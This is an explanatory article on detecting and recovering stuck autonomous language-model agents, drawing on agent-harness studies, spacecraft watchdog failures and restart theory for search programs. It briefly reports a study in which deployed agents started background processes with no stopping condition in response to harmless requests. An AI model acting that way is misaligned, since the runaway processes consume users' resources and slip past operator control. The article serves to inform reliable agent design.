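# External interruption versus internal repair for recovering stuck autonomous agents

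## What it means for an agent to be stuck, and the ways to free it

An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. It is stuck when it is still running or waiting but making no progress towards that goal. For example, it may repeat an action that has already failed, or wait for a reply that will never come. A stuck agent keeps using time and money until something ends the run.

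Engineers have two broad ways to free a stuck agent. External interruption changes what happens to the agent or what it sees, but not the model inside it. Examples include a time limit, a warning message, a restart or a person taking over. Internal repair changes the model itself, either by altering its computation during a run or by retraining it. The problem predates language models, but most recent work on it concerns agents built on them.

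### How a language-model agent runs

A language model takes in text and outputs text. An agent runs that model in a loop. For example, when someone asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, the model receives the request and outputs a command that runs the test. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, executes the command and adds the result to the text. The model then receives the longer text and outputs its next command. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has only about 100 lines of code, built around a loop that calls the model, runs its commands and appends the output.

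The context is the text available to the model when it chooses its next action. The trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent reasoned, did and observed in one run. In a long run, the context no longer contains the full trajectory, because the harness has to summarise or drop old steps to fit the model's input limit. The model's weights are numbers set by training that stay fixed while the agent works. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and the current context, so they change at every step.

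Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, writes the cycle as

$$s_t = \text{context}(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi_\theta(s_t), \qquad o_t = \text{env}(a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ the observation that comes back, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$. The weights carry no index $t$, since nothing that happens during a run changes them. After a failure, then, the agent can improve only through a change in its context. An uninformative error message leaves the model with nearly the same input as before, and nearly the same input tends to produce the same action. The notation also separates the two kinds of remedy. External interruption acts on $s_t$, on $o_t$, or on whether there is a next step at all, and internal repair acts on $\pi_\theta$.

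### Forms of being stuck

In a hang, the agent has issued a tool call that never returns. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, studied one common cause, commands that prompt for input before they act. For example, the version-control program git may prompt for a password, or the package tool Corepack for permission to download. They ran 125 such commands in an open terminal with nobody typing, and 123 hung. In three public collections of agent trajectories, they counted 1,345 calls that were waiting for input, 339 of them at Corepack's prompt.

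An agent can repeat itself exactly even when its tools work. In an example from *DeLoop* (2026), an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of servers on a grid, marking each server it found. It ran the same search three times without marking anything and received the same coordinates each time. *DeLoop* counts this as a loop because both the call and its result match an earlier step.

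An agent can also alternate between two actions, such as repeatedly opening a settings menu, finding nothing and closing it. A check that compares each action only with the previous one cannot detect this, so *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer's screen, also looks for a repeated pattern of two to four actions at the end of the recent history.

In rephrased repetition, an agent restates the same plan in different words, as when "look at the config file" becomes "inspect the configuration". *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) measured a similar behavior in two unnamed models. It classified reasoning as stagnant when consecutive steps had a Jaccard similarity above 75%, meaning that the two texts shared more than three quarters of their combined vocabulary. Stagnant reasoning appeared in 3.6% of the first model's samples and 55.3%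 of the second's. Exact repetition, defined as the same tool call with the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns, appeared in 12.4% and 28.9%, respectively. At least 26% of the second model's samples therefore contained stagnant reasoning but no exact repetition, and a detector that compared only tool calls would have missed them. The similarity test also misses cases, because a real paraphrase like the config file example shares few words with the original and scores low.

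Stuck agents are hardest to spot when their activity looks like progress. The catalogue of failures in *Sentry* (2026) includes agents that keep gathering information after they have enough, and agents that produce plans without acting on them. For example, a research agent that has confirmed a composer's birth year in two sources might still be opening a tenth page. Its actions and their results are all new, but they bring it no closer to answering. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which tested deployed agents with access to email and chat, found a related failure in which agents responded to harmless requests by starting background processes that had no stopping condition.

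An agent that is working normally can also look stuck from outside. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that built the software library scikit-learn. The build took 232 seconds and worked through 66 files, but the agent's command kept only the last five lines of output, so no progress was visible for almost four minutes. An agent waiting for a remote server has to poll it repeatedly, and "still running" may be the correct answer three times in a row. Yang and colleagues examined 52,953 shell commands issued by the coding agents of six developers. The harness cut off 81 of them at a time limit, and 27 of those were loops the agent had written on purpose to wait for a build or some other unfinished job.

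A finer definition of repetition helps only partly. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts repeated pairs of state and action, because an old action can be useful once the state has changed. By this measure, an agent that reruns a test after editing the code is not repeating itself, but one that is polling still is, because the visible state stays the same until the result it is waiting for arrives.

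### Why every detector makes mistakes

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) considers networks of machines in which a step or a message can take any length of time. In such a system, waiting longer for a reply can't show whether a process has crashed or is just very slow. The paper therefore describes failure detectors by two properties. Completeness requires the detector to eventually suspect every crashed process, and accuracy limits how often it suspects a process that is still running. Either property is easy to achieve alone, completeness by suspecting every process and accuracy by suspecting none. A detector for stuck agents can make the corresponding errors of missing a stuck agent or flagging one that isn't stuck.

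Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, turned this into quantities that an engineer can measure. Detection time runs from the crash to the moment when the detector begins to suspect the process for good. For accuracy they used the time between one mistake and the next, $T_{MR}$, and the time a mistake lasts, $T_M$. The chance that the detector is right about a healthy process at a random moment is then

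$$P_A = \frac{E(T_{MR}) - E(T_M)}{E(T_{MR})}$$

and the average rate of mistakes is $1/E(T_{MR})$. Take a detector that trusts a healthy process for 12 seconds, wrongly suspects it for 4, and so on in turn. It is right 75% of the time. A detector that trusts for 3 seconds and suspects for 1 is also right 75% of the time, yet it errs four times as often. If every suspicion triggers an interruption, the second detector is far worse, and a bare accuracy figure hides the fact.

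A shorter timeout ends stuck commands sooner but is more likely to kill working ones. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that kills a command after 60 seconds without output, or after 600 seconds in total. That rule ends a command stuck at a forgotten password prompt within a minute, but it would also have killed the scikit-learn build about a quarter of the way through. A limit of 240 seconds would let the build finish, but the agent would then wait four minutes at every unanswered prompt. Chandra and Toueg describe one compromise, lengthening the timeout each time it proves premature.

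Checking what a silent process is waiting for works much better than judging by its silence alone. Yang and colleagues built a tool that gets this information from the operating system. It detected 85.0% of the tested waits for input with no false alarms, but it covers only this one form of being stuck.

Loops are harder to judge, because even a perfect record of an agent's past steps doesn't show what it will do next. In the troubleshooting agents of *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), runs with Gemini-3-Flash contained repeated steps in 71% of successes and 59% of failures, so repetition was, if anything, associated with success. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) had models travel between Wikipedia pages by following links. On easy routes, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of tasks and recovered in 62% of those, so a monitor that stepped in at the first loop would usually have interrupted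 an agent that would have recovered on its own. On the hardest routes, the best recovery rate of any model was 12%, so the same monitor would nearly always have been right to step in. These models are no longer the strongest available, but the useful finding is that recovery depended on difficulty. Roitman makes a similar point about fixed limits: a rule that calls for help after 20 steps interrupts a task that needs 50 and lets a task that should take 5 run for another 15.

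### The possible responses

Someone who suspects an agent is stuck can respond in roughly ten ways. The table lists them broadly in order of how much they change the agent and its situation, from least to most.

| Response | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Lets the agent continue | Nothing |
| Stop | Ends a tool call, or the whole run, at a limit | Whether the call or run continues |
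| Block an action | Refuses one proposed action, so the model must choose another | The options at one step |
| Nudge | Places a short corrective message in the context | A few lines of context |
| Check in | Pauses the run while a person or monitor reviews it | Whatever the reviewer decides |
| Rewind | Returns the agent and its environment to an earlier saved state | The steps since that state |
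| Restart | Begins again from the initial state | The whole run so far |
| Hand over | Gives control to another model or a person | Who or what chooses the next actions |
| Steer | Adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run | The model's computation while steering lasts |
| Retrain | Adjusts the weights | The model in every later run |

The first eight are external interruptions, and only steering and retraining are internal repair. Handing over belongs with the external group even when another model takes control, because the original model comes back unchanged. The order is a poor guide to how much work each method loses or requires. Stopping a run may throw away an hour of work, while a nudge only requires writing a sentence. A rewind discards less than a restart, but it needs a harness that can save and restore the environment.

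Makers of coding agents disagree about when even the milder responses should begin. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls. OpenCode asks the user for permission after three in a row, so an agent alternating between two actions would never trigger the rule. Hermes appends a warning after two identical failures and can halt the agent after eight, but the halt is off by default. Codex and Pi have no stuck detection, and Pi's developers left it out deliberately. The study compares these designs without testing them, so it provides no evidence on whether a threshold of three works better than five.

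### Where the cause lies

The same symptom can come from the model, the context, the environment or the harness. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that step repetition was among the most frequent failures of every model it tested on terminal tasks, and that it was clearly more common in small models than in the larger GLM-5.2. All of them ran in the same harness, so the difference points to the model. Roitman describes a context fault in which the agent, as the history fills the model's window, retries what its own notes already record as a failure. A shorter summary can fix this without changing the weights. The environment can be the cause when other workloads on a shared machine make a command run several times slower, as Liu and colleagues observed.

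*BOXBOX* (2026) reports an agent that repeatedly checked on a long build because the harness's command tool returned too early. The remedy was to let the tool wait up to 180 seconds and return as soon as the command finished. Yang and colleagues ranked eight models on command-line tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B moved from seventh to third when they changed only how the harness connected a program's input.

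Some loops are visible in the code before any agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 public repositories of agent software, about 33 million lines of Python, for cycles that nothing forces to end. Without running the code, its tool, IAL-Scan, builds a graph of each project's loops, model calls, tool calls and growing message histories, with links that show which can lead to which. Wherever execution can return to its starting point, the tool checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A cap on an inner agent's turns is not enough if an outer loop can keep calling that agent forever. An exit that depends on the model's output is not enough either, because the model may never produce the right output.

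The scan produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, filtered these down to 74, which two of the researchers reviewed by hand, confirming 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. The other six had a limit that the tool did not detect, such as a framework's default of three iterations. Of the 68 loops, 17 were retries without a cap, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

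One confirmed case is in a project called LiteRAG, whose planner calls a model in a loop until it returns a plan that passes a check. If the reply is malformed, the code discards the error and tries again, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a request for "a real output" to the message history and calls the model again, so each failure also makes the next call longer and more expensive.

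The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those searched. That figure is best read as a minimum because the language-model filter was unstable (two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68), IAL-Scan missed seven loops that were found in a comparison with other methods, and the study leaves out any lack of progress that cannot be detected from source code, which would include most rephrased repetition. However, a confirmed finding means only that the loop can run without limit, not that anyone has seen it do so.

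Changing the model would be the wrong repair for these faults. A model retrained to write well-formed plans would trigger the LiteRAG loop less often, but the loop would still have no limit, and one awkward request could start it again. Hou and colleagues recommend caps on retries, time limits and budgets that cover the whole cycle. In a case like LiteRAG's, that takes a few lines of code. A cap will not produce a valid plan, but it ends the run with an error that a developer can investigate.

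## Watchdog timers: the Clementine and Mars Pathfinder spacecraft

Engineers were putting hard limits on stuck programs long before language models existed. A computer in a spacecraft or a pacemaker has nobody on hand to restart it, so many such computers have a watchdog timer that restarts them if they get stuck.

A watchdog timer is a counter that runs down from a set value. Healthy software regularly sends it a signal that returns the counter to that value, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the software hangs, the kicks stop, the counter reaches zero, and the timer resets the processor, which starts its program again from the beginning. If the counter takes two seconds to run down and the software kicks it every half second, a hang lasts two seconds at most. *Run-Time Methods for Making Embedded Systems Robust*, a set of UNC Charlotte lecture slides, states the design's underlying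 assumption that a healthy task will periodically send a heartbeat, a signal that it is alive.

### Clementine: the watchdog that nobody switched on

Clementine was an American spacecraft that spent two months mapping the Moon in 1994. On May 3 its controllers sent it towards the asteroid Geographos. Four days later, a computer problem caused a thruster to fire until the propellant was gone.

Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* gives the fullest account of the Clementine failure. The processor hit a floating-point exception, an arithmetic error it had already handled about 3,000 times. This time the data reaching Earth varied wildly and then froze. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect, probably because the hung processor could no longer act on them. A hardware reset then worked at once, but by then the spacecraft was spinning at 80 revolutions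 per minute with its fuel nearly gone, and the asteroid visit was cancelled.

The designers had foreseen runaway thrusters and written a software timeout to stop them. The timeout ran on the same processor as the other software, so it froze along with everything else. The project had left the processor's built-in hardware watchdog unused, over the objections of the lead software designer.

Accounts differ on what happened first. In *Learning from Other People's Mistakes* (2007), an article for the Aerospace Corporation, Cheng and Smith write that the computer froze just after commanding a thruster to fire. In *Crash and Burn* (2000), Ganssle blamed a sequencing error that opened the valves of four of the twelve thrusters, but he later wrote that the hung processor turned thrusters on. The order matters for judging whether the unused watchdog would have helped. If the processor stopped, a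 watchdog would have reset it within seconds and closed the valves. If the processor was running erratically, it might have kept restarting the watchdog's timer by accident, and the software team doubted that a simple watchdog would have caught the failure.

Controllers had plenty of warning, since they had already needed about 16 hardware resets to revive the software. The Space Studies Board's *Mission Implementation*, a review of the project, found that Clementine launched before the team had finished writing and testing its software, and that the operators were exhausted by the end of the mapping. Cheng and Smith add that engineers had prepared patches but not uploaded them. The earlier resets had got the spacecraft working again without changing the software.

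Cheng and Smith write that engineers on NEAR, a later asteroid mission, learned from Clementine and built the thruster cutoff into hardware. They also write that when NEAR's computer crashed, its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the cutoff ended each firing immediately and the spacecraft survived.

*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the report of the mission's review board, traces the trouble to a false alarm. NEAR's software aborted an engine burn because the sideways acceleration at ignition exceeded a limit of 0.10 m/s². The jolt was probably above 0.15 m/s², but it was a normal part of starting the engine. The spacecraft then went out of control because the abort script was missing a command. NEAR was silent for 27 hours, lost 29 kg of fuel and reached its asteroid 13 months late. The board concluded that the automatic fault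 protection had kept the batteries from draining completely but had possibly prolonged the recovery.

### Mars Pathfinder: resets first, then a repair

Mars Pathfinder landed on July 4, 1997, and a few days into the mission its computer began to reset itself (Jones, 1997). *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, by Jones, summarised a conference talk. Glenn Reeves, who had led the flight software team, replied with a first-hand account, *What really happend on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997).

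Pathfinder's single processor ran many tasks, and its operating system gave the processor to whichever ready task had the highest priority. Eight times a second, data from the instruments and other devices crossed a shared connection called a bus. One high-priority task, bc_dist, passed the results on to the other tasks. A second, bc_sched, set up the next round, and it first checked that bc_dist had finished. The failure went as follows:

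1. The weather task, which had low priority, took a lock on a shared list. Only one task at a time can hold such a lock.
2. Before it could release the lock, several medium-priority tasks took over the processor.
3. bc_dist needed the same lock to pass on new weather data, so it had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, which left the weather task no chance to finish and release the lock.
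5. bc_sched woke up, found bc_dist unfinished and triggered a reset of the whole computer.

Programmers call this priority inversion, because a high-priority task waits for less important ones. Reeves explained that data already collected survived a reset in memory as long as the power stayed on, correcting Jones's earlier statement that every reset lost data. But the reset did end the current set of commands from Earth, so the rest of that day's work had to wait until the next day.

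The resets kept the lander usable, but they could not stop the fault from recurring whenever the weather task and the medium-priority tasks were busy together. To remove it, the team on Earth repeatedly ran the same activities in the laboratory while a recorder logged what each task did. According to *Priority Inversion* (Reeves, 1999), they reproduced the fault, diagnosed it and found a likely fix in under 18 hours.

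The team fixed the problem by switching on priority inheritance, which temporarily runs a task holding a lock at the priority of the most important task waiting for it. The weather task would then outrank the medium-priority tasks long enough to release the lock. Changing this single variable affected every lock of the same kind, including ones that had caused no trouble, so the team asked the operating system's maker, Wind River, about side effects and tested the change extensively before sending it. They transmitted only the differences between the old software and the new. The lander could hold two copies of its software, and *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999) reports that the team always kept one of the originals so that they had a clean version to start from.

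Pathfinder's resets needed no diagnosis and came within one bus cycle, but each lost part of a day and left the cause of the fault in place. They also kept the lander able to receive the patch that removed the cause. Before sending that patch, engineers had to reproduce the fault and test the fix on the ground. Clementine's controllers reset the spacecraft by hand but never completed a repair.

A dependable reset can also make it easier to put off a repair. Reeves's team had seen the fault before landing and failed to reproduce it. They gave it low priority partly because they knew the computer would recover. Reeves defends that choice, and it seems fair, since a reset on the surface of Mars set the mission back a day at most.

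The same reset can be dangerous at another moment. Shortly before Pathfinder entered the Martian atmosphere, an unexpected message made the team suspect that the spacecraft was running an old version of its software. They had barely ten minutes to send a reboot command, which would take eleven minutes to arrive. NASA (2013) recounts that they did not want to reboot so close to entry unless they were certain. They hesitated even though they had designed and tested the lander to survive resets during descent. In 2019, reboots during the descent of Beresheet, an Israeli lunar lander, shut down its engine, and the spacecraft was lost.

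### Seven design rules

A usual rule for building a watchdog is to give the timer its own clock, because a timer that shares the processor's clock stops when that clock does and never reaches zero. Ganssle gives a bad solder joint as one possible cause of a stopped clock. Walsch (2013), in lecture slides on industrial systems, recommends a second, external watchdog for this reason and notes that software can accidentally disable an internal one. Clementine's thruster timeout shared far more than a clock with the processor it was meant to guard.

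A simple watchdog accepts any kick, however early. Crashed code often keeps executing instructions, and it may run the kick instruction repeatedly. A windowed watchdog also treats a kick that comes too soon as a fault. One chip that Ganssle describes can accept kicks only in the last quarter of the timeout, which on a one-second timer is between 0.75 and 1 second after the previous kick.

When several tasks share a processor, each must show that it is still running. Otherwise, a single working task can keep resetting the watchdog timer after the others have stopped. In Ganssle's scheme, each task adds one to its own count every time it runs, and a separate watchdog task checks the counts at a regular interval, such as once a second. At that interval, a task that should run every 50 milliseconds should have a count of about 20. A count of zero means that it has stopped, and a count of 400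 means that it is running far too often. The watchdog task kicks the timer only if every count is between a minimum and a maximum, then resets the counts to zero. Engineers find the limits by running the full test suite, for days if necessary, and recording the highest and lowest counts.

The kick must not come from a timer interrupt, a short routine that the hardware runs at regular intervals, whatever the main program is doing. Interrupts often keep working after every ordinary task has hung, so the kicks would continue and the watchdog would not reset the computer.

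Programmers may also want to suspend the watchdog during a long operation, such as erasing a large block of memory. If the operation then hangs, the watchdog can't interrupt it, and crashed code could also run the instructions that disable the watchdog. Ganssle prefers chips on which software cannot turn the watchdog off once it is on. A long operation can instead restart the watchdog timer after each stage, and a task that runs only once an hour can have a time limit of several hours.

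A reset can also hide the fault that caused it, so the system has to save a record first. Ganssle describes a product whose customers complained only that it had become slow. It was crashing and recovering up to several thousand times a second, with no other outward sign. NEAR's failure was known to everyone, but the spacecraft's main recorder had lost its data when the voltage dropped. Investigators took about six weeks to reconstruct the timeline from data left in other memories, and Hoffman and colleagues never reproduced the full sequence, even after more than 128 simulations. Pathfinder's engineers had a good recording and needed less than a day, although their fault may have been easier to diagnose.

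The last rule is to stop in a safe state when resets keep failing. If the cause survives the reset, the computer will fail again each time it starts. Ganssle mentions a recalled digital camera that could write faulty data to its permanent memory and then never start again. Cheng and Smith advise that a spacecraft should be able to reboot without getting stuck in an endless cycle, and to remain in a safe mode. The faulty software must also be unable to override that mode. Ganssle watched a watchdog close the lead shutter on an industrial gauge that measured steel with gamma rays, but the crashed code reopened it while a vice-president's head was in the beam.

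### Running is not the same as making progress

A watchdog that follows all seven rules can show that code is running and, with a window, that the timing is about right, but it still cannot show that the code is achieving anything.

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 software failures between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. In only 8 did the software fall silent or lag badly, which is the kind of failure a watchdog can detect. In the other 47 it produced wrong output. The reviewers judged that a reboot would have cleared 3 of those 8 failures and 1 of the other 47. That one was in a Patriot missile battery, where a rounding error grew the longer the system ran, so restarting would have removed it.

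These figures make resets look worse than they are. The collection contains only failures that did damage or came close to it, so it omits the many times a watchdog fixed a hang without incident. The judgements about reboots are also subjective. Pathfinder, for example, counts as a case that a reboot would not have cleared. That is right if clearing a problem means removing its cause, but the reboots still kept the mission going.

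Many simpler watchdogs would have missed Pathfinder's fault. The processor and the medium-priority tasks kept running, so a heartbeat from any of those tasks would have continued. The check in bc_sched caught the fault because it tested whether a specific piece of work had finished by a deadline. Such a test is possible when the work has a clear end and takes a predictable time, as each round on the bus did.

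Most of what a language-model agent does has neither property. Suppose an agent is stuck in a loop and completes a valid step every five seconds. A watchdog that resets at each step will never fire if its limit is longer than five seconds. With a shorter limit it will fire, but it will also stop every healthy agent that works at the same speed. No time limit can separate the stuck agent from the healthy ones, because they differ in what their steps contain, not in when the steps arrive. The agent from *DeLoop* that kept running one search on its grid would have kept resetting a watchdog with the longer limit indefinitely.

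Asking the agent to confirm that it is making progress is a poor substitute for Pathfinder's check, because the confirmation comes from the same model that is stuck. A closer match is a deadline for a result that the harness can verify, such as a drop in the number of failing tests within 20 steps. Like any fixed limit, this deadline will sometimes stop a healthy agent, such as one that spends its first 20 steps reading code. Detectors of repeated actions do not need a deadline, but they also make errors.

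### Which rules carry over to language-model agents

A watchdog is still the right tool for an agent that hangs on a tool call or a model call. Most of the design rules apply to that case with small changes.

| Rule | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Independent clock | Carries over. The time limit should run in a process that the agent cannot stop or edit, which matters most when the agent can run system commands. |
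| Window against early kicks | Mostly fails. Healthy steps can take less than a second or several minutes, so few steps are clearly too early. A burst of instant errors is an exception. |
| Check-in from every task | Carries over. Each sub-agent and background job needs its own check, since one busy sub-agent can hide another that has hung. |
| No kick from a timer interrupt | Carries over. A harness that reports itself alive on a schedule will go on doing so while a model call hangs. Only a completed step should count. |
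| No suspension during long operations | Carries over. A slow build should get a longer limit of its own, not an exemption. |
| Saved record of the cause | Carries over. The harness should store the trajectory before a restart discards the context. |
| Safe state after repeated resets | Carries over. After a set number of restarts, the harness should stop, withdraw the agent's access and call a person. |

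Ganssle also says a reset must cover every device connected to the processor, because crashed code may have left any of them in a bad state. For an agent, the equivalents are the files it has edited, the processes it has started and the messages it has sent. Restarting the agent empties its context but does not undo any of these. A harness can end the processes and, if it has saved copies, restore the files, but it cannot recall a sent email.

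A restart may also let an agent finish a task without any repair, because a language model usually chooses its output partly at random and may take a different route through the same task. Restarting flight software usually doesn't provide this variation. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996, the active controller of its navigation system failed on a calculation that was too large for it. Switching to the backup did not help, because the backup ran the same code on the same flight and failed in the same way.

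## How long to wait before restarting: randomised search programs

Computer scientists have studied the effect of chance on restarts most closely in solvers, programs that search for answers to puzzle-like problems such as making a timetable without clashes. Many solvers make some choices at random. The same solver may finish a problem in a second on one run and take a day on the next, because an unlucky early choice led it to search a huge set of possibilities that contains no solution.

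Anyone who knows the distribution of run times can work out, with a short calculation, how long to wait before restarting such a run.

### The expected time with a cutoff

Let $T$ be the time that one run needs, and let $F(t)$ be the probability that it finishes within time $t$. An operator stops every run that reaches the cutoff $t$ and starts a new one, paying a cost $c$ for each restart. If the runs are independent, each has the same chance $F(t)$ of finishing in time, so on average it takes $1/F(t)$ runs to get one that does. A run lasts $E[\min(T,t)]$ on average. Every run except the last leads to a restart, which makes $1/F(t) - 1$ restarts. The expected total time is therefore

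$$\frac{E[\min(T,t)]}{F(t)} + c\,\frac{1-F(t)}{F(t)}$$

Suppose 80% of runs finish in 10 steps and 20% take 1,000. Without a cutoff, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 208 steps. With a cutoff at 10, every run lasts 10 steps and 80% finish, so the average falls to 10/0.8 = 12.5. If each restart takes another 20 steps, perhaps because an agent has to reread the same files, the average rises by 20 × 0.2/0.8 = 5 steps, to 17.5.

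| Cutoff | Average steps, free restarts | Average steps, 20 per restart |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Never finishes | Never finishes |
| 10 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 35 | 40 |
| 500 | 135 | 140 |
| None | 208 | 208 |

If the cutoff is even one step too short, the program never finishes, so an operator who is unsure should choose a longer one. A cutoff ten times too long still removes most of the waste. The time a restart takes matters less in this example, because it would have to exceed 782 steps before the 10-step cutoff became worse than waiting.

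Restarts save no time when run times are memoryless, meaning that a run has the same chance $p$ of finishing at every step, however long it has already lasted. Then $E[\min(T,t)] = (1-(1-p)^t)/p$ and $F(t) = 1-(1-p)^t$, so their ratio is $1/p$ for every cutoff. A program with a 1% chance of finishing at each step needs 100 steps on average with or without restarts, and any time spent on the restarts themselves is added to that. Restarting helps only if a run that has gone on for a while has worse prospects than a new one. The scikit-learn build that took 232 seconds had better prospects the longer it ran, since every second of waiting brought it closer to the end.

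### Heavy tails

Real solvers' run times can vary far more than those in this example. *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* (Gomes, Selman and Crato, 1997) reports that the run times of some search programs fit distributions with an infinite mean and variance. The average run time of such a program never settles as more runs are recorded, because occasionally one run is long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

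A cutoff makes the average time to finish finite even when it would otherwise be infinite. Suppose that the chance of a run lasting longer than $t$ seconds is $1/\sqrt{t}$ for every $t$ above 1, so that 10% of runs last more than 100 seconds and 1% last more than 10,000. Without restarts, the mean is infinite. By the formula above, restarting every 3 seconds, with no delay for the restart itself, reduces it to 5.8 seconds, and even a poorly chosen cutoff of 100 seconds gives an average of 21 seconds.

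Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, added a controlled amount of randomness to existing solvers and reported speedups of several orders of magnitude on hard real-world problems. The solver in *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions* had to set true-or-false variables so that a long list of small conditions all held. Without restarts, it needed about a day for problems with 500 variables, but with restarts it solved problems with 1,000 variables in 15 minutes on the same computer.

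Other solvers gain much less from restarts. In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019), the best restart times made a solver only 1.393 times as fast on average. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) compared several search methods and found that restarts hurt all of them on the Market Split problem.

Restarts also help for reasons other than heavy tails. Many modern solvers record what they learn from each dead end and keep those records when they restart. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) notes that restarts help such solvers even when the solvers make no random choices, so differences in luck can't explain the benefit.

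### Restarting without knowing the run times

The formula requires $F$, which is often unknown. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that a single fixed cutoff is best when the distribution is known, and they devised a universal sequence of cutoffs for when it isn't:

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$$

The numbers are multiples of a chosen unit of time. A run twice as long follows every two runs of the same length. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets eight units in total. Runs close to the right cutoff therefore get a fair share of the time, whatever that cutoff is.

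The sequence is guaranteed to need at most on the order of $\ell^* \log \ell^*$ time, where $\ell^*$ is the best average time achievable with full knowledge of the distribution. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) points out that the logarithmic factor can make the sequence slower than not restarting at all, for instance when every run takes the same time. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) gives a simpler policy that draws each cutoff $t$ at random with probability proportional to $1/t^2$ and has a guarantee of the same order.

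In the example with runs of 10 and 1,000 steps, a universal sequence with a unit of one step first allows a run of more than 8 steps on its 31st attempt, after 64 steps of failed runs. It averages about 92 steps, which is worse than the 12.5 from restarting after 10 steps but much better than the 208 from never restarting. But if each restart takes 20 steps, the 30 restarts before that attempt add 600 steps, and never restarting would be far better. A unit of 10 steps would avoid the problem, but choosing it requires some idea of how long a successful run takes.

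Physicists study a different policy, stochastic resetting, which restarts a process at random moments regardless of its progress. *First Passage Under Restart* (Pal and Reuveni, 2016) presents a general theory of such processes. The theory's best-known rule is that occasional random restarts shorten the average time to finish if the standard deviation of the run time exceeds its mean.

*The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) explains the rule by asking how much longer a run will last if someone looks at it at a random moment. Long runs take up more time, so a random moment is more likely to fall within one. The average time remaining is

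$$\frac{E[T^2]}{2E[T]} = \frac{E[T]}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{E[T]^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This is longer than a new run's average, $E[T]$, exactly when $\sigma > E[T]$. In the running example, 96% of all steps belong to the 1,000-step runs. The standard deviation is 396 steps against a mean of 208, and a run interrupted at a random moment has 481 steps left on average. Starting again saves 273 of them, so the restart is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

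*First passage under stochastic resetting in an interval* (2018) applies the rule to a particle that wanders at random between two walls until it touches one. Returning the particle to its starting point saves time on average if the distance from that point to the nearer wall is less than about 28% of the gap between the walls. From there, the particle usually reaches that wall quickly but sometimes drifts away. If it starts near the middle, restarts only slow it down.

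The rule covers only rare, random restarts, and a well-chosen cutoff can help where they would not. If half of all runs take 10 steps and half take 100, the mean is 55 and the standard deviation is 45, so rare random restarts increase the average number of steps. But restarting every run that hasn't finished after 10 steps reduces the average from 55 to 20. The rule also counts a run as finished however it ends, even if an agent has submitted a wrong answer. *Universal criterion for selective outcomes under stochastic resetting* (Pal, Dagdug and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule does not carry over unchanged to the time until one particular outcome, such as a correct answer.

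### Tasks that no restart will solve

All these results assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. This is reasonable for a randomised solver on one solvable problem, but it may not hold for an agent given many different tasks. Suppose an engineer's logs show that 80% of runs finish in 10 steps and the other 20% are still going when the harness stops them at 1,000. The slow runs may have been unlucky, in which case restarting after 10 steps works very well. But they may instead have been on tasks the agent cannot do, in which case it would keep restarting forever on a fifth of the tasks.

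Timeouts usually have a mixture of causes, with some tasks being impossible and some runs going wrong on tasks that are possible. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible and one run in nine goes wrong on the rest, so that 80% of first runs again finish quickly. After one timeout, the task has a 50% chance of being impossible, and a restart succeeds 44% of the time. After two timeouts, the next restart succeeds only 9% of the time, and after three, 1%. A harness with these odds should restart once, perhaps twice, and then stop or call for help.

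Whether a coding agent fails seems to depend largely on the task. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B eight attempts at each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. The agent solved 77 tasks on every attempt and 28 on none. A ninth attempt at one of those 28 would probably fail too, though eight failures don't prove that a task is impossible.

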